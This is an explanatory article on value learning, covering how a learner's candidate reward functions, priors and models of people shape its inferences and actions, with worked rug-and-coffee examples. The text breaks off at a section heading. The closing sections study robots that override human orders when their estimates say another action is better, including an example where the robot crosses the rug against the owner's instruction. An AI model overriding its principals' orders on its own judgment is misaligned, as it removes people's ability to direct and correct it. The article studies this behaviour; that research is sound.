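# How the breadth of a reward hypothesis space shapes what a value learner will do

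## What a value learner is and how its candidate rewards enter its choices

A value learner is an artificial agent that starts out uncertain which goal it should pursue. It assigns probabilities to a set of candidate goals, usually reward functions, and revises the probabilities as it observes what people do, whereas a conventional agent pursues one fixed goal. The idea developed in AI safety research, and versions of it now appear in robotics and in the training of language models. The set of candidates is called the agent's *reward hypothesis space*. Designers decide how broad to make it, and their decision greatly affects how the agent behaves. Given the same evidence, an agent with one set of candidates may follow an order that an agent with another set would override, hedge against or fail to understand.

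Designers leave the goal open because people are bad at writing goals down. Chess is an exception, since a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). Rewards for household chores are harder to write. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt gets the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over.

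A robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a desk, with a rug in the way. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) sets out the terms for describing this task, which come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward. A *state* is a situation, here the robot's position in the room. An *action* is something the robot can do there, such as step to the left. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, and the *value* of a policy is the total reward the robot would collect, on average, by following it.

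Suppose crossing the rug takes four steps, two of them on the rug, and going round takes eight. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and each step on the rug reduces it by a further $w$, but the robot does not know $w$. The owner may not mind about the rug ($w=0$) or may mind a lot ($w=5$). Steps and rug contact are *features*, measurable properties of a situation that a reward function can weight. Crossing gives a total reward of $-4-2w$ and going round gives $-8$, so the robot should cross if $w$ is below 2.

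The term "value learner" comes from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey worried that a very capable agent built on reinforcement learning would maximise its rewards, an aim that does not match human goals, and would therefore often work at cross-purposes with people. The paper instead proposed an agent that could learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, which scores whole histories of interaction. In the central passage, quoted in the *value learning* entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, the designer supplies "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule that gives each one a probability based on the agent's history. The agent then weights every function in the pool by its probability. The designer therefore has to choose both the candidate functions and what counts as evidence for them.

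### From behaviour to belief to action

Most later work fills in Dewey's outline in the same three steps. The designer first chooses a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to the candidates before any evidence comes in. The choice of prior matters a lot in practice, because behaviour usually leaves much about the reward undetermined. In the rug example, we give each value of $w$ a prior probability of one half.

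Next comes a model of how a person with a given reward function would behave. The usual one is the *noisily rational human*, who chooses better options more often without always choosing the best. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ from a set $C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

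The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, $\beta = 0$ describes someone who chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the choices become perfectly optimal. Bayes' rule then turns the person's choice into a *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r).$$

Suppose the owner carries a cup to the desk and walks round the rug. With $\beta = 0.5$, an owner with $w=5$ would do this with probability 0.95, and an owner with $w=0$ with probability 0.12. The robot's probability for $w=5$ therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If the robot assumed a much more erratic owner, with $\beta = 0.1$, the same walk would raise that probability only to 0.62. A choice is evidence only about the ways in which the options differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers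 one of two paths that both end at the goal, which is evidence about the rug but not about the goal.

Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls this kind of agent risk-neutral. With a probability of 0.89 on $w=5$, the average rug penalty is about 4.4 and crossing is worth about −12.9, so the robot goes round.

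### When only the average matters

If the agent will get no further evidence about the reward, the last step has a surprisingly strong consequence. Suppose rewards are linear in features, so that $r = \theta \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the total amount of each feature that the policy picks up on average. For the route across the rug, that is four steps and two contacts. Averaging over the candidates gives

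$$E[\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)] = E[\theta] \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The right-hand side depends on the belief only through the mean weights, so the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of one reward function, the *posterior mean reward*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for rewards that assign a separate number to every state, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended it to the *assistance game*, a model in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. In that model, the result applies after the human has stopped teaching.

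A robot can learn a lot about the reward without changing its choice if that choice depends only on the mean of its belief. Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies, where a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If its belief over $\theta$ is uniform, the mean is 1/2 and 50 of each is the best batch, with an expected worth of 50 against 45 for either of the others. If the person then makes one of each, the robot's belief narrows to the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The range has shrunk by two thirds, but the mean is still 1/2, so the robot still makes 50 of each. If the person makes two staples instead, the mean falls to 1/6 and the robot makes 90 staples.

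So uncertainty alone does not make an agent of this design cautious. The design also has uses beyond toy problems. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies it to networks that score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. Each of several networks represents a reward hypothesis, and a step's score is the weighted average of the networks' scores.

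The width of the belief matters again if the agent can still learn. The robot with even odds on $w=0$ and $w=5$ expects −9 from crossing and −8 from going round. If it could ask the owner first, it would cross if $w=0$ (−4) and go round if $w=5$ (−8). That averages −6, which is 2 better than going round without asking. A robot certain of $w=2.5$ would have the same mean but gain nothing by asking. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, whose story could have ended well if the genie had checked whether the wish for gold covered food.

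A risk-averse agent's choices also depend on how widely its candidate rewards are spread. In a small grid world from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner knows the reward of every tile fairly precisely except one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After seeing demonstrations, a learner that maximises the posterior mean goes straight through that tile, because it values this route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. If it instead maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the short cut drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

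### Probability times stake

An average conceals which candidates produce it. To see them, compare two actions $a$ and $b$:

$$E[r(a)] - E[r(b)] = \sum_i p_i \,\bigl[r_i(a) - r_i(b)\bigr].$$

Each candidate's influence on a choice between two actions equals its probability times the difference between the values it assigns to them. Even a very improbable candidate can have the most influence if that difference is large enough. The size of the values alone doesn't matter, so a candidate that assigns the same enormous value to both actions has no influence.

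Suppose an action, compared with doing nothing, is worth +1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001. Its expected value is about −9, so the agent refuses it despite being 99.9% sure that it is good. The agent would accept only if the probability of the bad case fell below about 1 in 10,000. The candidate reward that assigns −10,000 is a *tail hypothesis*, meaning a low-probability candidate under which some action is extremely good or extremely bad. Refusing may well be the right decision, but it depends on the difference between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, which evidence is often too weak to distinguish. If the agent saw its owner perform the action, the probability of the tail hypothesis would fall almost to zero, since a noisily rational person hardly ever does something worth −10,000. Ordinary behaviour in situations where the tail hypothesis agrees with all the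 other candidates does not change its odds relative to them.

Limiting the size of rewards also limits how much a candidate reward can affect a choice. Ramachandran and Amir keep every reward between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ and discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so every policy's value lies between $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. A candidate with probability $p$ can therefore contribute at most $2pR_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the difference in expected value between two policies. If rewards are unbounded, there is no such limit, and even a candidate with a tiny positive probability can't be safely ignored.

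### Three kinds of breadth

"Broad" can mean that the candidate rewards give weight to more features, that they cover a wider range of magnitudes, or that the agent spreads its belief over more of them. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to $w=0$ and 0.1 to $w=5$. The mean penalty is 0.5 and crossing is worth −5, so the robot crosses. Broadening in any of these three ways can make it go around instead.

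*More features.* A cat sleeps beside the rug, and the designer adds a feature for disturbing it, with a penalty of 0 or 8 at even odds. The expected reward for crossing drops to −9, so the robot goes round. The robot also learns less about the rug from the owner's detour. Starting from even odds on $w$, the detour raises the probability of $w=5$ to 0.89 if only the rug could explain it, but to 0.66 if the cat could too. With more features, each piece of behaviour has more possible explanations and supports each one less. In a test from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen. The learner has to find out that the arm's distances from the stove and the cat matter, as does the direction of the blade, but that its distances from a mug, a piece of Lego and a Rubik's cube do not.

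Replacing $w=5$ with $w=50$, as if the rug might be an heirloom, widens the range of magnitudes without changing the probabilities. The robot is still 90% sure that the owner does not mind, but the mean penalty is now 5 and crossing is worth −14, so the robot goes round.

If the range stays at 0 to 5 but the robot gives equal probability to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean rises to 2.5, crossing is worth −9, and the robot again goes round. Spreading belief over more candidates changes the robot's choice here only because it moves the mean. If the belief had spread evenly on both sides of 0.5, the robot would still have crossed.

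Real designs seldom change one of these alone, since a new feature needs weights, and the weights need a range and some probabilities.

### Rewards outside the space

Bayes' rule updates a candidate's probability by multiplying it, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes this exception when it says that surprising evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis "unless it is zero to begin with". Designers usually assign these zeros by omission. A robot with no feature for the cat gives probability zero to every reward function in which the cat counts, and an owner who spends a year steering it away from the cat may only teach it something false about a feature it does have, such as the rug. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical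 Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a real robot arm with this problem. It argues that keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because the robot still assumes that one of its candidates is right.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the prior gives the truth nonzero probability. For a value learner, this means that the true reward function is one of the candidates. A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions, which may include realizability, are false. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) hold that AI systems normally have misspecified objectives because human preferences are too complex to codify.

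How much this matters depends on what the agent needs from its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a guarantee that holds even without realizability: over any run of evidence, a Bayesian learner's predictions are worse than those of a given candidate by at most $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the candidate's prior probability. With an even prior, this bound is about 10 bits for a thousand candidates and about 20 for a million, so breadth does little harm to prediction. The guarantee does not extend to much else. Without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, and estimates of a mean can be arbitrarily bad. A value learner of the standard design acts on the mean.

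The learner's model of the human can also be misspecified, and adding reward functions does not correct it. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that modeled everyone as noisily rational. The wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that models the person as noisily rational infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

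## Learning from demonstrations: the prior settles what behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Its main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The condition is that, in every state, the action the policy picks is worth at least as much as any other. Infinitely many reward functions meet this condition, including every constant one, as Choi and Kim (2011) point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes all policies optimal.

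In the rug example, crossing takes four steps, two of them on the rug, and going round takes eight. If every step carries a penalty of $s$ instead of 1, and each step on the rug carries an extra penalty of $w$, going round is optimal whenever $w \ge 2s$. An owner with $s=1$ would go round whether $w$ was 5 or 5,000. An owner who cares about nothing ($s=w=0$) would find both routes equally good, so they might go round too. An owner who likes walking ($s=-1$) would go round even if they didn't care about the rug ($w=0$).

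Some differences between reward functions are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified the changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in an environment. One can multiply every reward by the same positive number, move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, or apply *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

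Other differences between reward functions affect behaviour once the environment changes. If someone takes the rug away, the owner who minded it will use the short route, and the owner who likes walking will keep taking the long one. Watching people in several environments can therefore reduce the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that has seen only one room has to choose on other grounds. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin.

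### What each prior assumes

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best guess with a probability distribution, an approach called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They assume a noisily rational demonstrator, for whom the value $Q^*(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the total reward from doing so and behaving optimally afterwards. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, which excludes people who are still learning the task. For any two reward functions and any demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule then gives

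$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

If both reward functions predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

Ramachandran and Amir discuss several priors. The *uniform* prior makes every reward between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ equally likely in each state. It suits a designer who knows only the range, although the range is itself a strong assumption. A designer who doesn't want to pick a range can use an *improper* prior, which gives equal weight to every real number, so its total weight is infinite.

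*Gaussian* and *Laplace* priors suit problems in which most states have negligible rewards. Both peak at zero, but the Laplace prior has a sharper peak and longer tails. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a state's reward lies more than 5 from zero is about 1 in 1.7 million under the Gaussian prior and 1 in 1,200 under the Laplace. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's earlier method, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, so that method implicitly assumes a prior too.

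The *Beta* prior is meant for planning tasks, where most states are worth little and a few goal states are worth a lot. It has peaks at both ends of the reward range, but the formula in the paper is symmetric, so a state is as likely to have a reward in the top tenth of the range as in the bottom tenth (about 20% each). A task with one goal among hundreds of states would need a version weighted toward low rewards.

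These priors treat each state's reward as independent of the others, which wastes information when similar states have similar rewards. For a set of dungeon adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir built a prior that links states differing in a single fact, such as whether a door is locked. With it, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with a uniform or a Gaussian prior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises the idea by letting the prior be any stochastic process over the rewards. Many designers still use the default. For example, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the prior as the place for domain knowledge but adopts a uniform one.

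### When the average contradicts the demonstrations

Ramachandran and Amir's learner acts on the posterior mean reward. Choi and Kim showed that the resulting policy can contradict the demonstrations it came from. Their example has five states in a row, with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. The best policy always tries to move right, as the demonstrations do. The learner knows the three middle rewards and must infer the other two, each between 0 and 1. Under the posterior mean, jumping back is the best action at the left end, and with a uniform prior it is also the best action in the second state. The single most probable reward function gives the correct policy in both cases.

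Choi and Kim blame the averaging, which includes infinitely many reward functions that don't fit the behaviour. The range of allowed rewards also contributes. They centre their Gaussian priors on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but cutting them off at 0 and 1 moves the means to about 0.47 and 0.54. So before it sees any behaviour, the learner expects the two ends of the row to be worth nearly the same.

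They also compared the two methods in larger grid worlds, giving each learner ten demonstrations of 50 steps. With 36 unknown weights and the correct Gaussian prior, the policy from the posterior mean fell short of the expert's by 2.21 and the policy from the most probable reward function by 0.16. The most probable reward function gave the better policy in seven of the eight settings with results for both. Under the uniform prior, though, the posterior mean was always closer to the true weights.

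Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the posterior mean gives the best policy on average over the posterior still holds. But that average includes reward functions under which the demonstrations were mistakes, and a designer who trusts the demonstrator may not want to hedge against those. If the learner instead acts on the most probable reward function, it ignores every unlikely one, however high the stakes.

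### Why good behaviour does not limit the stakes

A demonstration can show what someone prefers without showing how strongly. Suppose we multiply a reward function $R$ by a positive number $k$. All the values $Q^*$ grow by the same factor, so a noisily rational person picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, kR) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{a' \neq a} e^{-\beta k\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')]}}.$$

If $a$ is the best action under $R$, every exponent is negative and the probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows. People with $k=1{,}000$ and $k=1{,}000{,}000$ would both choose $a$ practically every time. Seeing $a$ therefore counts against small values of $k$ but hardly changes the odds between two large ones, so the upper tail of the posterior keeps the prior's shape. Further good choices don't help distinguish between large values, since a product of numbers very close to 1 is also close to 1. A mistake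 would be much more informative, because the probability of choosing a worse action falls exponentially with $k$.

Under the improper prior, if the demonstrator makes only good choices, the posterior has infinite total weight and no mean. For the same reason, a robot that has received only one order has no maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's calculation favours large rewards even more, because it treats the denominator of the choice probability as a constant when the denominator actually depends on the reward function. Without that denominator, adding 1 to the reward of every state makes a reward function more probable without changing behaviour. Choi and Kim include the full denominator.

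The following example shows how much can depend on the largest reward that the designer allows. Suppose the designer knows only that the owner dislikes the rug, so $w$ is positive. A half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a standard bell curve, has a mean of 0.80. A half-Cauchy prior has a density proportional to $1/(1+w^2)$, which falls so slowly that the mean is infinite. If the designer cuts it off at a largest value $M$, the mean is

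$$\frac{\ln(1+M^2)}{2\arctan M},$$

which is about 1.6 for $M=10$, 3.0 for $M=100$ and 4.4 for $M=1{,}000$. A robot that loses 1 per step would take no extra steps to avoid one step on the rug under the half-normal prior. Under the three half-Cauchy priors it would take up to one, two and four. The median of the half-Cauchy prior barely moves, so the robots with different cut-offs largely agree about what is likely. With the cut-off at 1,000, values of $w$ above 10 have a total probability of only 6% but supply two thirds of the mean. A uniform prior is more sensitive still, with means of 5, 50 and 500.

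Now suppose the robot watches the owner choose between one step on the rug and five extra steps, and assumes $\beta = 0.5$.

| Prior on $w$ | Median | Mean | Mean if the owner goes round | Mean if the owner crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Half-Cauchy, cut off at 10 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Half-Cauchy, cut off at 100 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Half-Cauchy, cut off at 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 15 | 1.2 |

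The cut-off matters more than before if the owner goes round the rug, but hardly matters if the owner crosses it, because someone who put the penalty for stepping on the rug in the hundreds would not do so to save five steps. So a robot needs to see people accept a penalty to learn how large the stakes are. People rarely demonstrate this for outcomes they would never accept, so the prior has the most influence where the stakes are highest. Bounding or normalising the rewards makes the mean finite, but someone still has to choose the bound.

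### Candidates supplied by a language model

Several recent systems use a language model to produce the candidate hypotheses or their probabilities. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model generates hypotheses about a person's preferences and a prior over them, then reasons about what the person would choose and updates the probabilities after each action. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the short lists of goals in earlier work with open-ended Python programs, which can express subgoals, their order and continuous constraints. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the language model provides the likelihood instead. It predicts how a person with each candidate goal would act and compares this with what the person did, so the robot doesn't need to compute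 an optimal policy for every goal.

These methods make it much easier to add features. A language model can suggest that the owner is avoiding the cat even if no programmer thought of cats. But any hypothesis the model doesn't generate still has probability zero, and some systems deliberately exclude others. *AutoToM* (2025), which infers people's mental states, removes unlikely hypotheses before the Bayesian calculation starts. This is sensible for a system that only has to infer what someone probably thinks, but a value learner that did the same would discard unlikely hypotheses without checking how much would be at stake if they were true. A hypothesis in words also leaves the magnitude open, since "the owner dislikes the rug" is compatible with any positive $w$.

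### When the learner must also infer how people plan

No simple model captures all the ways people are forgetful, biased and short-sighted, so it seems natural to make the learner's model of the person uncertain too. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) took a step towards this by using a joint prior over reward functions and policies, and noted that one could also put priors on the discount factor and on how the environment works.

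Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when the space contains every possible way of planning. They define a *planner* as a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

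Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. The owner who walks round the rug may dislike it and plan well, love it and always pick the worst available route, or go round it regardless of what they want. A rational planner with $R$, an anti-rational planner with $-R$ and an indifferent planner with a reward of zero make identical predictions. Taking the rug away would show whether the owner simply likes walking, but no experiment can separate these three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever policy the agent follows, its regret (the value lost by not acting optimally) is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function in the space.

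Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains $\pi$ yields $\pi$ with a little extra code, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
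2. A short program can turn $\pi$ into a *degenerate* pair, such as the indifferent planner with zero reward, or a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Any sensible pair $(p, R)$ has a mirror image that needs only two extra minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function, so the two are about equally simple.

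Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples, but the theorem does not establish it. A full account of someone's biases would have to give the size of each one and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. And simplicity depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

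The mirror image alone can disable a standard value learner. At even odds between $R$ and $-R$, the posterior mean reward is zero, so every action looks equally good. If the minus signs add three bits to the program, a simplicity prior gives $R$ odds of 8 to 1. The mean is then $\tfrac{7}{9}R$, and the agent acts as if it knew $R$. Its behaviour therefore depends on how the programming language happens to encode minus signs, and no amount of watching people can correct this. If the prior favours the greedy pair instead, the agent's best policy is to copy the person, including their mistakes.

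### Assumptions that rule out the mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner can't get these from observation. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

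Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few such assumptions suffice. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They assumed the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. In one version, they also assumed the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they trained the network to plan optimally before fitting it to the demonstrations. In another, they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks.

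The demonstrators were simulated people in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some discounted the future inconsistently and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. On average, an agent optimising the inferred reward function collected 67% of the maximum reward if the learner assumed optimal demonstrators, 80% if it assumed noisily rational ones, 86% if the network started out near optimal and 90% if the learner knew most of the rewards.

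Without the near-optimal start, the figure was about 3%. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. In new grid worlds, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. So a learner can predict people well and still have learned almost nothing about what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the method because a network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner led to 98% of the maximum reward, and the learned planners led to about 87%. The exact planner did better with all the demonstrators who made no random errors, including the biased ones. With the noisily rational demonstrator, however, it led to only 9%. The value of flexibility therefore depends on how wrong the fixed model is.

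### Which errors about people are tolerable

A designer who keeps a fixed model of people needs to know which errors in that model the learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate asked when a learner with unlimited data and a wrong model still infers a reward function with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal people tolerates no error. One that assumes noisily rational people succeeds as long as real people take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best, this learner tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$.

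Even a wrong $\beta$ can do harm in a new environment. Suppose that $w=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, so the owner goes round the rug 88% of the time. A learner that knows each step carries a penalty of 1 but assumes $\beta=0.1$ will conclude that $w=12$. It still ranks the two routes correctly. But in a room where avoiding one step on the rug takes ten extra steps, it will take a detour that the owner would not.

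None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.95. Adding $0.95\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward doesn't change the behaviour the learner predicts, so observed behaviour gives no reason to reject the addition. With the owner's discount factor, only $0.90\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ leaves behaviour unchanged, and the remaining $0.05\,\Phi(s')$ is a real reward for entering $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in the kitchen, the learned reward function in effect adds a reward of 50 for every visit there.

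The 2022 paper assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors with a distance that is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They concluded that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

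In the kitchen example, a narrower range of magnitudes would help, since a prior that favours small rewards makes large values of $\Phi$ improbable. Restricting the form of the reward function helps much less. Skalse and Abate found that their results barely change if, for instance, the learner considers only rewards linear in certain features. Extreme restrictions can remove the sensitivity, but for uninteresting reasons. For example, if only one transition in the environment can have a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so an error in it is harmless.

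### Options that the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger bag will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

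Or suppose a locked door blocks the way round the rug, and the robot believes the door is open. The owner minds crossing the rug ($w=5$) but has to. If the robot starts from even odds between $w=0$ and $w=5$, with $\beta = 0.5$, seeing the owner cross makes it 95% sure that the owner doesn't mind. If it had known the door was locked, it would have stayed at even odds.

Freedman and colleagues tested robots that were wrong about a person's options, using grid worlds with patches of lava and a prior that always included the true reward function. They measured how much reward each robot lost compared with one that knew the person's options. In most cases it lost nothing, because the error was too small to change its policy. The average loss was close to zero if the person's options included the best one. If the robot wrongly believed that the person had the best option, the average loss was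 0.23 when the robot knew about all the person's real options and 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when it had missed some of them.

In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. One simulated person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other route and included shorter routes with less lava that the person didn't have. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. The wrong list of alternatives was enough to cause this error, without any appeal to perverse planning.

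Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of what the person might have done. A longer list is more likely to contain something worse than the person's actual choice, which makes a complete reversal less likely. It does not prevent the peanut error, which arises because the robot's list contains an option the shopper never noticed. They also suggest that the robot check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

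## A robot taking orders: missing and superfluous features

A robot can also learn what people want from the orders they give. Unlike a demonstration, an order requires the robot to decide whether to obey. A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who has switched on manual driving by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how such decisions depend on the features in the robot's candidate rewards in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

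The model is an assistance game with many rounds. In each round the robot has several possible actions, and each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$. The reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$, and only the human knows the weights $\theta$. The human, who is noisily rational, orders one of the actions. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate, even if the human ordered a different one. The robot's action in one round doesn't affect which actions are available in the next.

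*Obedience* is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. *Autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it collects on average, compared with following the order $o$:

$$\Delta = E[\theta \cdot \phi(a) - \theta \cdot \phi(o)].$$

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct and it acts on the posterior mean, its advantage is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. More generally, if a robot's estimate converges to the true weights, its advantage rises to the maximum and its obedience falls to the probability that an order is optimal. The robot can gain more when the human is erratic, but it takes longer to do so because the orders are noisier evidence.

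### Orders that no candidate supports

The robot always takes the action that is best under some candidate, so it never follows an order to take an action that is not best under any of them. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, which have features $[-1,-1]$, $[0,0]$ and $[1,1]$. With weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the actions are worth $-(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, $0$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The middle action can at most tie with the others, so the robot treats an order to take it as a mistake.

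But perhaps the middle action is the only one that doesn't disturb the cat. Adding this as a third feature changes the middle action's list to $[0,0,1]$ and gives the other two actions a third entry of 0. The middle action is then best whenever $\theta_3 > |\theta_1+\theta_2|$. Only a robot with the third feature can make sense of the order.

Whether the robot follows an order that some candidate does support depends on how it estimates the weights. Milli and colleagues recommend the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. After a single such order, this estimate does not exist, because larger weights always fit better, as they do with good demonstrations. Capping the overall size of the weights solves this. If the cap is high enough, some candidate gives the order a probability above one half, so the best-fitting candidate does too. Every other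 action is then less probable under that candidate. A noisily rational human is most likely to order the best action, so the ordered action is best under the estimate and the robot obeys.

A robot that acts on the posterior mean may disobey the same order because of its prior. Suppose the robot with the coffee starts out 95% sure that the owner does not mind it crossing the rug ($w=0$) and gives the remaining 5% to $w=5$. The owner orders it to go round. If $w=5$, going round is worth 6 more than crossing, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the owner would give this order with probability 0.95. If $w=0$, going round is worth 4 less, and the probability is 0.12. After the order, the robot is still 70% sure that the owner does not mind. The mean penalty is about 1.5, below the threshold of 2, so the robot crosses the rug. A maximum-likelihood robot would obey, because the order is far more probable under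 $w=5$.

### Too few features and too many

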